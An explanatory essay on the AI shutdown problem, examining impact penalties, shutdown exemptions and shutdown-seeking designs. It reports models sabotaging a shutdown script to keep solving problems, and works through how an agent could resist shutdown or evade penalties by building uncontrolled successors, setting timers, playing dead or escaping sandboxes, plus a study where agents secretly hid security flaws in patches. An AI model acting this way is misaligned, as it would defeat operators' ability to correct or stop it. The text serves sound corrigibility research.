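Thorstad's June 2026 version of the shutdown problem drops Soares and colleagues' ban on the agent causing the shutdown button to be pressed. It covers only circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and it replaces the button with a request to shut down, which can come with reasons.

Thorstad answers Thornley's first theorem by arguing that a request can change an agent's preferences. A dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent might likewise prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so the agent may now prefer shutdown for its own reasons. And an agent that cares about people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to manipulating the button, because that would now defy those wishes.

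Experiments on language models give this some support. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got past the script and went on to later problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In follow-up work, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how or why to shut down. These results show that clear requests can matter a great deal, but not how a model would behave if it had much to lose, or whether it would invite a shutdown that nobody had requested.

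The argument from evidence also depends on what the agent values. Suppose a shutdown request convinces the agent that continuing has a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worth −20, and is otherwise worth 1. Continuing is then worth −1.1 on average, so the agent prefers to stop. If its task reward leaves that outcome out, continuing is still worth 1 and the request gives the agent no reason to stop. Designers add impact penalties because the task reward leaves things out, so this mechanism is least reliable in the cases the penalties are meant to cover.

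Goldstein and Robinson (*Shutdown-seeking AI*, 2024) go further than Thorstad and propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that their proposal can overcome the worry that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down. But dropping the ban altogether seems unnecessary for an agent that also has a task. A rule could allow the agent to cause a press only by informing its operators.

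Designers could build this rule into the penalty by dropping the exclusions and changing the baseline, so that the penalty compares each action with doing nothing in a world where the operators knew everything relevant that the agent knows. If the agent has a fault and informed operators would certainly press the shutdown button, an honest report leads to the same result and incurs no penalty. Silence leaves a 0.95 chance of staying on and incurs a penalty of 1.9. Inventing a fault, or damaging something to cause alarm, also incurs 1.9, because informed operators would have had only a 0.05 chance of pressing the button if the agent had done nothing. Truthfully reporting that there is no fault no longer incurs a penalty.

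This baseline also has drawbacks. The agent could now incur a penalty for doing nothing, so it might interrupt its operators constantly. It would also have to predict what well-informed people would decide. If it wrongly believed they would leave it running, it would incur a penalty for reporting the fault but not for keeping quiet.

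## Would an exempted agent arrange its own shutdown?

Under a stepwise baseline, an agent would seldom shut itself down, even though an exemption can remove the penalty for doing so. With entry exclusion, self-shutdown has no penalty and scores 0 in the running example. Waiting scores 1 − *p*, which is higher unless a press is certain. The same is true of any task whose reward never falls below zero, because waiting incurs no penalty and the agent can only gain by staying on.

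### When leaving pays

An agent gains by arranging its own shutdown if it expects its remaining rewards to add up to less than zero. Designers can cause this by accident when they subtract a point per step to stop an agent from dawdling. In the Safe Interruptibility gridworld, the agent loses 1 point per step and gets 50 for reaching the goal, so an agent that could shut itself down without penalty would do so if it were more than 50 steps from the goal. Raising all the rewards above zero removes this incentive, but it also means the agent loses more reward if an operator shuts it down.

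A penalty that recurs at every step has the same effect. If the baseline is a history of inaction, the agent is still penalized for a change it made long ago. Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.1 per step and an old change incurs a penalty of 0.3 per step, for a net loss of 0.2. If quitting ends the episode and incurs a single penalty of 2, an agent without an exemption quits only when more than 10 steps remain. With entry exclusion, it quits immediately. The stepwise baseline penalizes the old change only once, which removes this motive. The agent also benefits from quitting if the penalty applies to staying on, as it does when lasting shutdown is the null action.

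### A certain shutdown cancels the penalty

The agent could also use a planned shutdown to escape penalties for what it does beforehand. Turner's 2018 version of AUP includes a long-term penalty based on what the agent could achieve at the end of a set period. The penalty compares this value if the agent carries out its plan and then does nothing with the value if it does nothing throughout. If the agent is certain to be off by the end of the period whatever it does, both values are zero, so the long-term penalty is zero for every plan, however destructive.

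The impact unit also falls to zero, which triggers Turner's safeguard, a penalty of 1.01 on every action except the null action. Turner proved in a lemma that this safeguard makes the agent do nothing.

If shutdown were exempt from the penalty, the agent could make its own shutdown certain. Suppose nobody plans to press the switch, but the agent can set a timer that will turn it off right after the job and that it can't cancel. The job is worth 0.9 done carefully, or 1 with a short cut that ruins all three auxiliary goals. The short cut normally carries a penalty of 2, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. Without an exemption, setting the timer first doesn't help, because that also carries a penalty of 2. Under entry exclusion, setting the timer carries no penalty, and once it is running, the agent has no future abilities for the short cut to ruin. The agent therefore takes the short cut and scores 1.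 Turner's safeguard would prevent this by adding 1.01 to the short cut's penalty, so the agent would score higher by working carefully without setting the timer.

The safeguard works poorly for agents with a fixed finishing time. If a cloud provider stops every job at midnight, an agent that knows this may do nothing all day. The safeguard also requires complete certainty. If the timer has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the penalty for the short cut is only 0.002 at the running example's fixed weight. Turner's formula handles this case better because it divides by the impact unit, which should shrink in roughly the same proportion.

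An agent that learns about shutdown only from experience may never become certain that it will happen. Martin and colleagues prove that an idealized learning agent's estimate of its chance of dying on its present course falls towards zero, whatever the real risk, because the agent never observes its own death. Such an agent would rarely trigger the safeguard, but it would also underestimate *p*. In the running example, the advantage of waiting over disabling the switch equals the agent's estimate of *p*, so the longer the agent survived, the less reason it would have to leave the switch alone.

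### Leaving a successor behind

The exit becomes more attractive if the agent can leave without abandoning its task. Suppose it can build a helper that the operators' switch doesn't stop. The helper obeys the agent and could work on any auxiliary goal, but once the agent has assigned it to the task and gone off, nobody can give it new orders. Suppose also that the task is worth 1 if it gets done, whoever does it. These are the scores with the stepwise absolute penalty:

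| What the agent does | *p* = 0.05, no exemption | *p* = 0.05, entry exclusion | *p* = 0.95, no exemption | *p* = 0.95, entry exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Builds the helper and stays on | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Builds the helper, assigns it the task and goes off | −0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the agent stays on, the helper counts as a gain in ability, because the agent can pursue its auxiliary goals through the helper even after a press. Shutting down replaces this gain with a loss. Without an exemption, the loss is small only if the agent would probably have been shut down anyway, so the plan scores higher than waiting only when *p* is above 2/3. Entry exclusion leaves out the loss, so the plan scores higher at any *p* above 0. Operator-only exclusion still penalizes self-shutdown, so it gives the same scores as no exemption. A compensating reward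 on the task would raise the score for waiting to 1 in every column, and the plan would have no advantage.

The plan depends on the task still counting toward the agent's goal after shutdown. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that is off collects no reward, so leaving a helper behind scores 0 at best. If the goal is about the state of the world, such as keeping the floors clean, the helper's work still counts. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) discusses similar questions for AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes reward. AIXI would probably make copies or descendants if it believed they would serve its own goals, and whether it would kill itself depends on what it had learned to expect afterwards. An agent that expects its operators to restart it and credit it with the helper's work therefore has the same incentive to leave a helper and shut down as an agent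 with a goal about the world.

### Which penalties a successor defeats

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong worked out when this kind of plan succeeds. An agent in a gridworld can build a second robot from parts beside it. The agent is rewarded when either robot first steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and the penalty measures changes in how well the agent could achieve this. The agent starts eight steps from the red button. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is about 0.43, and it would be 0.9 if the agent were one step away.

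If the baseline is a history of inaction and the penalty applies to gains in ability, the agent must stay at least eight squares from the red button, so it has to take a long, winding corridor to the blue one. The second robot can use the short corridor, which passes right beside the red button. Its going that way doesn't raise the agent's attainable utility, because the agent can't make it turn aside. If the robot would obey a shouted order to step on the red button, its position would count towards the penalty. The agent therefore evades the penalty by giving up control. The robot still has to avoid pressing the red button, but it can go close enough to press it.

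A penalty on lost ability is harder to evade. In another version of this world, the second robot has no legs, so the agent must give it the agent's legs. The agent can then no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by building a robot that obeys its orders, but such a robot only extends the agent's abilities.

With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the successor escapes the penalty completely. The agent programs it to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction. During construction, the agent's best way to reach the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Afterwards the agent takes the null action forever, which never incurs a penalty. Rollouts of inaction partly fix this by making the stepwise baseline behave like a history of inaction that begins when the agent creates the successor.

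Armstrong's general results, without that fix, are:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction | History of inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Defeated | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's own ability | Defeated | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | Defeated | Mostly defeated |

Armstrong thinks a capable agent could probably still get around an absolute penalty by controlling its successor just enough to avoid a loss, but not enough to register a gain. This is a serious problem for AUP, which relies on its penalty on gains to protect the off-switch.

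Even without creating a successor, an agent can evade a penalty on what it is able to do by restricting its own future actions. For instance, if it can lock itself out of turning while it walks, it can go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. Shutdown is the most complete restriction of this kind, and an exempted agent incurs no penalty for it.

An exempt shutdown could defeat even the penalty on lost ability, though Armstrong doesn't consider this case. The agent could build the legless robot and switch itself off, and the robot could then take the agent's legs. The only loss of ability would be the shutdown, which is exempt.

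### Krakovna's and Turner's replies

Victoria Krakovna replied that better auxiliary goals would limit the problem, because a successor escapes the penalty only if it achieves none of them. Designers could reward reaching any state except the one just before the agent builds the successor. If the agent does nothing, the world stays in that state. An active successor would soon change it, so the difference would appear in a rollout and the agent would be penalized for building the successor.

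Armstrong answered that a penalty for building a successor isn't enough to deter an agent if other useful plans incur larger penalties. An agent that builds a successor and then does nothing avoids all later penalties. Krakovna agreed that this could benefit the agent and gave the winding road as an example. A stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize a driving agent each time it steers away from a crash, but letting a successor drive avoids these penalties.

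An exemption could also undo Krakovna's repair, which adds an auxiliary goal to detect what the successor does after the agent is off. Excluding shutdown from the penalty entirely would remove that comparison too. To keep the repair, the exemption should cover only the agent's loss of its own abilities.

In 2018 Turner expected that creating a high-impact successor would count about as much as being one. Turner later proposed using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal and penalizing only gains, reasoning that an agent builds a successor to do better at its task, so any benefit should register as a gain. In the running example, leaving a helper behind raises the expected task value by *p* and adds 2*p* to the penalty, so the agent waits. Self-shutdown incurs no penalty because losses don't count, so this design already contains an exemption.

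Turner's full version also changes the scaling. In the Correction gridworld, an agent using this version left the off-switch alone at weights above 0.125 and wasn't penalized for finishing. But a critic objected that the version can't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, because an agent that breaks a vase without becoming better at its task incurs no penalty.

Armstrong also found a way for a successor to evade this version. If the agent finishes building the successor on time, the successor holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent pauses for a turn during construction, the successor starts one turn late but skips that delay. Building and pausing therefore have the same value at each step, so the penalty never registers a gain. Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem was an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and thought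 it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution existed.

### Effects that outlast the agent

Shutting down an AI can leave harm behind if machines it built, even simple ones, keep running. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to paint a car pink, and it builds self-replicating nanomachines to do the work. Switching off the AI doesn't stop the machines. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if people can readily switch it to one with very little net impact. An abortable version of this plan would include a command that makes every nanomachine, including the copies, quietly destroy itself. An exemption that depends only on whether the AI is off would treat both plans the same way.

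The AI also needs a safe way to switch off. Yudkowsky's shutdown utility function is meant to make an agent switch itself off and do nothing else. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* explains why this is difficult. An agent that valued staying off might build a successor that used all the matter in the universe to prevent accidental reactivation. Giving every outcome the same utility wouldn't work either, because the agent's behaviour would be undefined and its systems might carry on doing something harmful.

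Under the proposed standard, the agent should shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome directly. A rock would meet that standard, so the function must also work in a generally intelligent agent that would make paperclips if it had a paperclip goal.

An exempted agent has less reason to guard against reactivation, because the exemption removes a penalty but doesn't reward staying off. In the running example, self-shutdown scores 0 whether or not someone might restart the agent later. The agent's actions before it shuts down are the greater danger.

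Designers could limit this danger by specifying which shutdowns qualify. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can't leave. Designers can restrict the set, for instance, to shutdowns that happen within five minutes of deployment or without the agent creating remote successors. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that successors may be hard to measure in practice.

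They also study whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will do so in a similar one. Suppose every policy within a margin ε of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average. They prove that, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best takes fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average, provided the policy doesn't "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, so an exemption that relied on resemblance could cover an agent that only appeared to be off.

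### Making shutdown the goal

Some researchers want the agent to seek shutdown. Martin and colleagues suggested that an agent with negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, destroying itself once it became capable enough to do so. Goldstein and Robinson developed this into a design in which the agent's final goal is to be shut down, and an "unfriendly environment" prevents shutdown until the agent develops a dangerous ability. The operators can also offer shutdown in return for useful work.

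For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. An agent that can't break the code works for its operators to earn access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is safer than most final goals because success ends the agent's activity. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips might make a million and still use more resources to be sure it had succeeded. An agent that has shut down can't do this, but if it expected only one chance to shut down, it might first try to disempower people so that they couldn't interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to shut down directly would be more reliable, since people might stop an agent that tried to take control.

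Permanent and temporary shutdown carry different risks. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown might set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think an agent that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to entrench itself. But readers of an online version of their proposal objected that such an agent might try to make restarting it impossible, even by starting a nuclear war. If it regarded its copies as itself, it might try to destroy them too.

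Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build successors that also seek shutdown, because it would face the same safety problems as human designers. This is one of the weaker parts of their case. People want the agents they build to be safe because they will have to live with them, but an agent that only wants to be off may not care what its successor does after it shuts down. The argument works better while the first agent is still waiting for permission to shut down, since a rebellious successor could then interfere with its shutdown.

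Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the agent a primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of being useful if it can't. Like a safety valve that opens under high pressure, the design should trigger shutdown when the agent becomes too capable. Conitzer warns that an agent might pursue this goal in harmful ways:

- It might blow up the world to make sure that it was off.
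- It might first create other powerful AIs to check that its shutdown had worked.
- It might delay while it made large changes to improve its chances or prepare backup plans.
- It might take other actions just before leaving to help similar AIs shut down, if it reasoned that they would then do the same for it.

Conitzer proposes making a harmless exit easier than these alternatives. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is just strong enough that a breakout would worry the designers. A simple, fast and reliable off-switch sits just outside it, and the outer sandbox is as hard to escape as possible. To guard against manipulation, designers could let the agent out of the inner sandbox if it solved puzzles about what other people think, provided the puzzles were easier than manipulating its users.

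The goal also needs careful wording. An agent told only to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down, and one told only to be off might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, and asking it to do so "gracefully and quickly".

Conitzer sketches a proof that this would stop developers from ever creating a dangerous AI, but the proof needs strong assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI with such intermediate abilities before building a dangerous one. That AI must leave immediately by the intended route, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a company whose agent keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox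 and try again.

### What an exemption could borrow

Conitzer regards impact penalties as complementary, because they could discourage the agent from doing anything except pressing the button. Exempting every kind of shutdown would undermine this effect, since the exemption could also cover destructive ways of shutting down. Designers could instead exempt only the loss of the agent's own abilities when it uses an official off-switch, and still penalize any damage it causes in reaching the switch.

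The exemption should also require the agent to shut down promptly. An agent that set a timer to switch itself off after the job wouldn't qualify, so it couldn't use the timer to cancel penalties for its remaining work. But designers should not adopt the positive reward for shutdown, because the agent in the running example, able to shut down without penalty, would do so as soon as shutdown was worth more to it than the task.

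The agent needs a separate penalty for leaving a successor behind, because it loses little by shutting down when a press is already likely. One option is to adapt the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues and measure what a newly started agent could achieve in the world left behind. Let *D* be the average change in this value across the auxiliary goals, compared with waiting, and give it a weight of 2. Under the exemption, leaving a successor then scores 1 − 2*D*, while waiting scores 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.95, the agent prefers to wait only if *D* exceeds 0.475.

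A compensating reward on the task would raise the score for waiting to 1, so any *D* above zero would be enough. If the successor worked without affecting anything the auxiliary goals measured, the reward would still produce only a tie.

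## Does an exemption survive when the penalty is learned?

The designs so far assume that somebody writes the penalty and the exemption by hand and that the agent calculates both correctly. In a large system, at least part of the penalty would come from training. This could happen in three ways, each with its own risk to the exemption:

- **Learned values:** The designers write the formula, and the agent learns the attainable utilities that go into it. The exemption is still a line of code, but the numbers around it may be wrong.
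- **Learned penalty:** A model learns from people's judgements which changes they object to, and its prediction serves as the penalty. The model also has to learn the exemption from examples.
- **Trained policy:** The designers subtract the penalty from the reward during training, and the finished agent acts without calculating it. The agent may become cautious in general without learning that shutdown is an exception.

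Nobody seems to have trained an agent on an impact penalty that exempts shutdown and then checked whether the exemption still worked. The closest tests measure how often language models resist shutdown with and without written permission to shut down, but those models had no impact penalty. The rest of the evidence is indirect.

### When the learned values are wrong

In the running example at *p* = 0.95, an agent that waits has an attainable utility of 0.05 on each auxiliary goal. Suppose operators rarely switched the agent off during training, and the agent estimates this value at 0.6. Disabling the switch then appears to raise each goal by only 0.4, so the penalty falls from 1.9 to 0.8. Disabling now scores 0.2 and waiting scores 0.05, so the agent disables the switch. Any estimate above 0.525 has the same result. Operator-only exclusion doesn't help, because the error is in the penalty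 for staying on and the exclusion removes a penalty for shutting down.

The agent makes this choice only if the error affects the auxiliary values more than the task value. If it also believed that waiting gave it a 0.6 chance of finishing the task, waiting would score 0.6 and the agent would wait. But separate networks may learn the two kinds of value, so their errors can differ.

A compensating reward on the task leaves more room for error. Waiting then scores 1, so any auxiliary estimate below 1 is good enough. The compensating reward is also an estimate, but waiting can outscore disabling the switch even when that estimate is far too low. With the auxiliary values at 0.6, a compensating reward of 0.2 instead of 1 gives waiting a score of 0.24, just above the 0.2 for disabling the switch.

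### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

The main test of AUP with learned values used SafeLife, a set of game levels that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built for studying side effects. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures such as AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up the problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

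SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

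The earlier AUP gridworlds had dozens of states, so the experimenters could give each state a random reward. SafeLife has billions of states, so Turner and colleagues trained the penalty in stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary goal. A second network spent 1 million steps learning the attainable utility for it.
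3. The agent trained for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easiest version | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
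| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Agents with a cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But they usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. AUP was better suited to that task because it penalizes changes mainly to the extent that they are hard to reverse.

The results also depended on how well the network learned the auxiliary values. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. More complicated goals tended to do worse, apparently because they were harder to learn. At a weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

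The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. A separate test on the easiest task gave some agents a new level in every episode, and every version of AUP still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. This is good evidence that a learned penalty can reduce ordinary side effects in a fairly complex world.

The SafeLife experiments provide little evidence about exemptions, because SafeLife had no off-switch. If there had been one, the penalty would probably have protected it poorly, because the penalty looked only one step ahead and used no rollouts, like that of the model-free agent that failed the Correction test.

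### After SafeLife

In his 2022 thesis, Turner moved from the penalty formula to a game between a person and an AI. The person tells the AI its goal only after some delay. Until then, the AI tries to stay able to do well on average across the goals it might receive. This captures why side effects matter, but it gives the AI a reason to avoid being off when the goal arrives, unless being off is one of the possible goals. Designers would then have to decide how likely that goal should be, which amounts to choosing an exemption. Turner doesn't claim to offer a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

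Later work applied similar penalties to language models. Overman and Bayati tested their version on 300 software bugs, in an experiment that didn't include shutdown. For each bug, an agent wrote three patches, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models scored the patches. Always choosing the most thorough patch fixed 29 per cent of the bugs but let through a flaw 55 per cent of the time. The penalty met its target of limiting flaws to 5 per cent and fixed 14.3 per cent of the bugs, compared with 12 per cent for always choosing the most basic patch.

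### Learning what people object to

AUP measures changes in what the agent itself can do, so it doesn't need people's opinions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point by contrasting penalties that protect an agent's own options with rules that protect other people. It also describes how Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a penalty for side effects from feedback. Their agent puts its task first and then reduces side effects within a "slack", the amount of task performance it may give up.

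This ordering is risky for an off-switch. In the running example at *p* = 0.95, waiting gives up 0.95 of the task's value. If the slack is smaller than that, the agent may not wait, however strongly people object to disabling the switch. A compensating reward on the task would fix this, because waiting would no longer reduce the task's value and the learned penalty could determine which of the two actions the agent takes.

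*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that an agent can also learn which actions are reversible without any judgements, from the order in which observations occur. For example, a whole vase comes before a broken one and never after it. Shutdown is hard to assess this way because the agent observes nothing while it is off. If operators restart it, its next observation may look like the start of any other day, so even a long shutdown could appear harmless and reversible. A penalty based on these estimates might accidentally exempt shutdown, and also the abilities that the agent would gain by preventing shutdown.

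In the comments on *Low impact*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether designers should have an AI learn the concept of impact or define it themselves. In the entry, Yudkowsky argues for finding a simple core to the idea of having few side effects, since a list of everything to avoid would be long and incomplete.

Christiano replied that nobody needs to write such a list. An agent could avoid changes that it predicts people would call problematic if asked. It might predict badly at first, but it could treat uncertain cases with care. An agent that can't learn the complicated concept of an "important change" but can learn the simpler one of a "big change" could still use a change's size to predict its importance. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, a competent learner that recognizes big changes should do at least as well as one that gives every big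 change a 1 per cent chance of being important. Christiano added that learning had a better record than writing definitions by hand and would fit more easily into existing systems.

Yudkowsky didn't assume an explicit list either, but he doubted that training would teach the right category. One of his worries was that the AI would raise too many false alarms for people to check. Ten people each making 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can examine 440 items, so they won't reach a catastrophic act that the AI flags but ranks 1,000th.

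The other worry was that a learned concept could fail when the AI becomes more capable and considers plans unlike any in its training, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier. The AI's own planning might select for such failures. Christiano considered the same change, from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one that might choose plans partly because they look low-impact. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people need to understand the concept explicitly for it to keep working after that change. Yudkowsky called safety systems that nobody understands "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster".

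### A rule with one exception

An exemption makes the penalty harder to learn because shutdown is a big change that people want the agent to allow. Suppose people label 10,000 changes as acceptable or problematic, and five of them are operator shutdowns. A model that learns "large losses of ability are problematic" will get all five wrong, but it can still be 99.95 per cent accurate if it gets everything else right. High average accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the model has learned the exemption, which is also why Nayebi's error bounds need a limit on the worst error.

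The running example shows how much error is tolerable. Let the penalty be 2 times the predicted probability that people would call the result problematic. Let *e* be that prediction for an operator shutdown, where the right answer is 0, and let *h* be the prediction for disabling the switch, where the right answer is 1. Then

$$\text{score(wait)} = (1-p) - 2pe, \qquad \text{score(disable)} = 1 - 2h$$

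and the agent waits only if

$$h \;>\; \frac{p}{2} + pe$$

At *p* = 0.95, waiting scores 0.05 and disabling the switch scores −1 under a perfect model. If the model has lost the exception completely, *e* is 1 and waiting scores −1.85, so the agent disables the switch even though it correctly predicts that people would object.

Christiano's advice to treat uncertain cases with care works less well for shutdown, because predicting an objection gives the agent a reason to resist. For most other side effects, extra caution only reduces task performance somewhat. If the model's predictions about the switch are all uncertain, at 0.6 for both events, waiting scores −1.09 and disabling scores −0.2.

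The operators could resolve the uncertainty by saying that shutdown is fine, but agents don't necessarily learn to ask them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained versions learned to ask for clarification in unfamiliar tasks where the contact was ambiguous. Those agents were small, so this is only weak evidence about more capable ones.

Yudkowsky's objection applies mainly to *h*. Even if the model handles shutdown perfectly, the agent needs only one way to stay on with *h* below 0.475. Moving its program to another computer for "maintenance" might be one. A planner that searches thousands of options is likely to find the model's mistakes, so good predictions on typical cases offer limited protection.

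Designers could train a model to compute the general penalty and write the exemption by hand. If a signal from the physical switch showed that a shutdown came from the operators, a line of code would set *e* to 0. This protects the exemption from gaps in the training examples, provided the agent can't fake the signal. The model would still have to recognize new ways of disabling the switch.

### When steps towards shutdown earn a reward

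Human judgements can also mislead a learner because they mix what people want with how they expect to get it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may only want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when an AI mistakes the means for the end.

Their main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the stepping stone gives −1 and the goal gives a large reward *M*. An agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the stepping stone at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state.

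With *M* at 20 and ε at 0.01, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 1 instead of −1, because people value it as the way to the goal. Going round the circuit then earns about 0.21 per step under the learned reward, and staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

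Marklund and colleagues prove that in this world even a small fixed amount of confusion between reward and long-run value leads to the worst result, if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this confusion. If people compare single steps and consider where each one leads, the method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. This seems to have happened in practice when an agent with a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

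They extend the argument to shutdown but neither prove nor test this part. If people want an agent to shut down, they will approve of steps towards shutdown. An agent that treats those steps as valuable in themselves may stay on to keep taking them. Suppose the learned reward gives 10 for shutting down and 1 for each step spent beside the switch. With 100 steps left, the agent does best by standing beside the switch for 99 steps and pressing it on the last. If it could run indefinitely and didn't discount later rewards much, it might never press the switch.

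This is mostly a problem for designs that make shutdown the agent's goal. An exemption only removes a penalty, so it gives the agent no reward to pursue. But a learned exemption could become a reward by accident. If people approve when an agent saves its work and reports a fault before shutting down, the model may learn to reward saving and reporting, and the agent could repeat them without ever shutting down.

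### Caution without the exemption

The penalty applied to the SafeLife agent only during training. Afterward, its network chose actions without computing the penalty, so there was nothing to exempt shutdown from. Whether such an agent accepts shutdown depends on what it learned in training.

Turner, who had proposed AUP, argued in 2022 that each reward in this kind of training adjusts the network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. It doesn't automatically give the agent the goal of getting reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognize rubbish and carry it to the bin without caring about the reward itself. On this view, the reward formula doesn't describe what the trained agent will value, so adding an exemption for shutdown to the formula doesn't ensure that the agent will value shutdown differently from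 other losses.

The exemption fails most clearly when nobody presses the switch during training. The reward is then the same at every step with or without the exemption, so the exemption can't affect what the agent learns. The agent may still learn from other penalties to avoid losing abilities, and it could extend this habit to shutdown when it first encounters a switch.

The agent may not learn the exemption from a few shutdowns. Suppose operators switch it off in 20 of 10,000 training episodes. The exemption sets the penalty to zero in those 20, which stops penalizing shutdown but doesn't train the agent to accept it. The agent still learns to avoid large losses from thousands of penalties in the other episodes. To protect the off switch, designers would also need episodes in which the agent disables it and incurs the full penalty, since training can't discourage an action the agent never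 tries.

Training might instead give the agent a goal that nobody chose. Turner proves in the 2022 thesis that, in a range of situations, the best policies for most reward functions avoid deactivation. An agent that learned an unintended goal and planned well would therefore probably have a reason to stay on, even if its training reward exempted shutdown from the penalty.

Turner now thinks agents that pursue reward for its own sake are more likely than the 2022 argument suggested, but still does not expect them. Language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. The exemption in the formula would directly affect the behavior of an agent that pursues reward, as would any loophole in it.

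There is good evidence that penalties in training can teach simple rules. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks, rewarding the outcome and separately penalizing rule violations. The rules included checking a condition before acting and not repeating a request that somebody had just refused. Agents trained with only the outcome reward learned the tasks but broke the rules. With the penalty, nearly all episodes had no violations and success rates stayed high. In a harder test, where a small model rarely finished the task, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth.

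These rules apply whenever the situation arises, so the results don't show whether an agent can learn general caution together with one important exception. The violations were also easy for a program to check, while recognizing every way of disabling a switch would be much harder.

### Training indifference to the length of a run

Another option is to train the attitude to shutdown directly instead of relying on a penalty to preserve it. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) followed an approach Thornley has been exploring and trained agents that don't prefer long runs to short ones. Their agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown.

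Each agent plays the same level 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward for a coin of value *c* on attempt *i* is

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here λ is a constant below 1 (not the AUP weight), *k* is the number of possible run lengths, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* gives the best short run and the best long run the same starting reward. The first factor then lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often.

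For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the best long run earns 0.9 and the best short run earns 1.11. The agent can't remember which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

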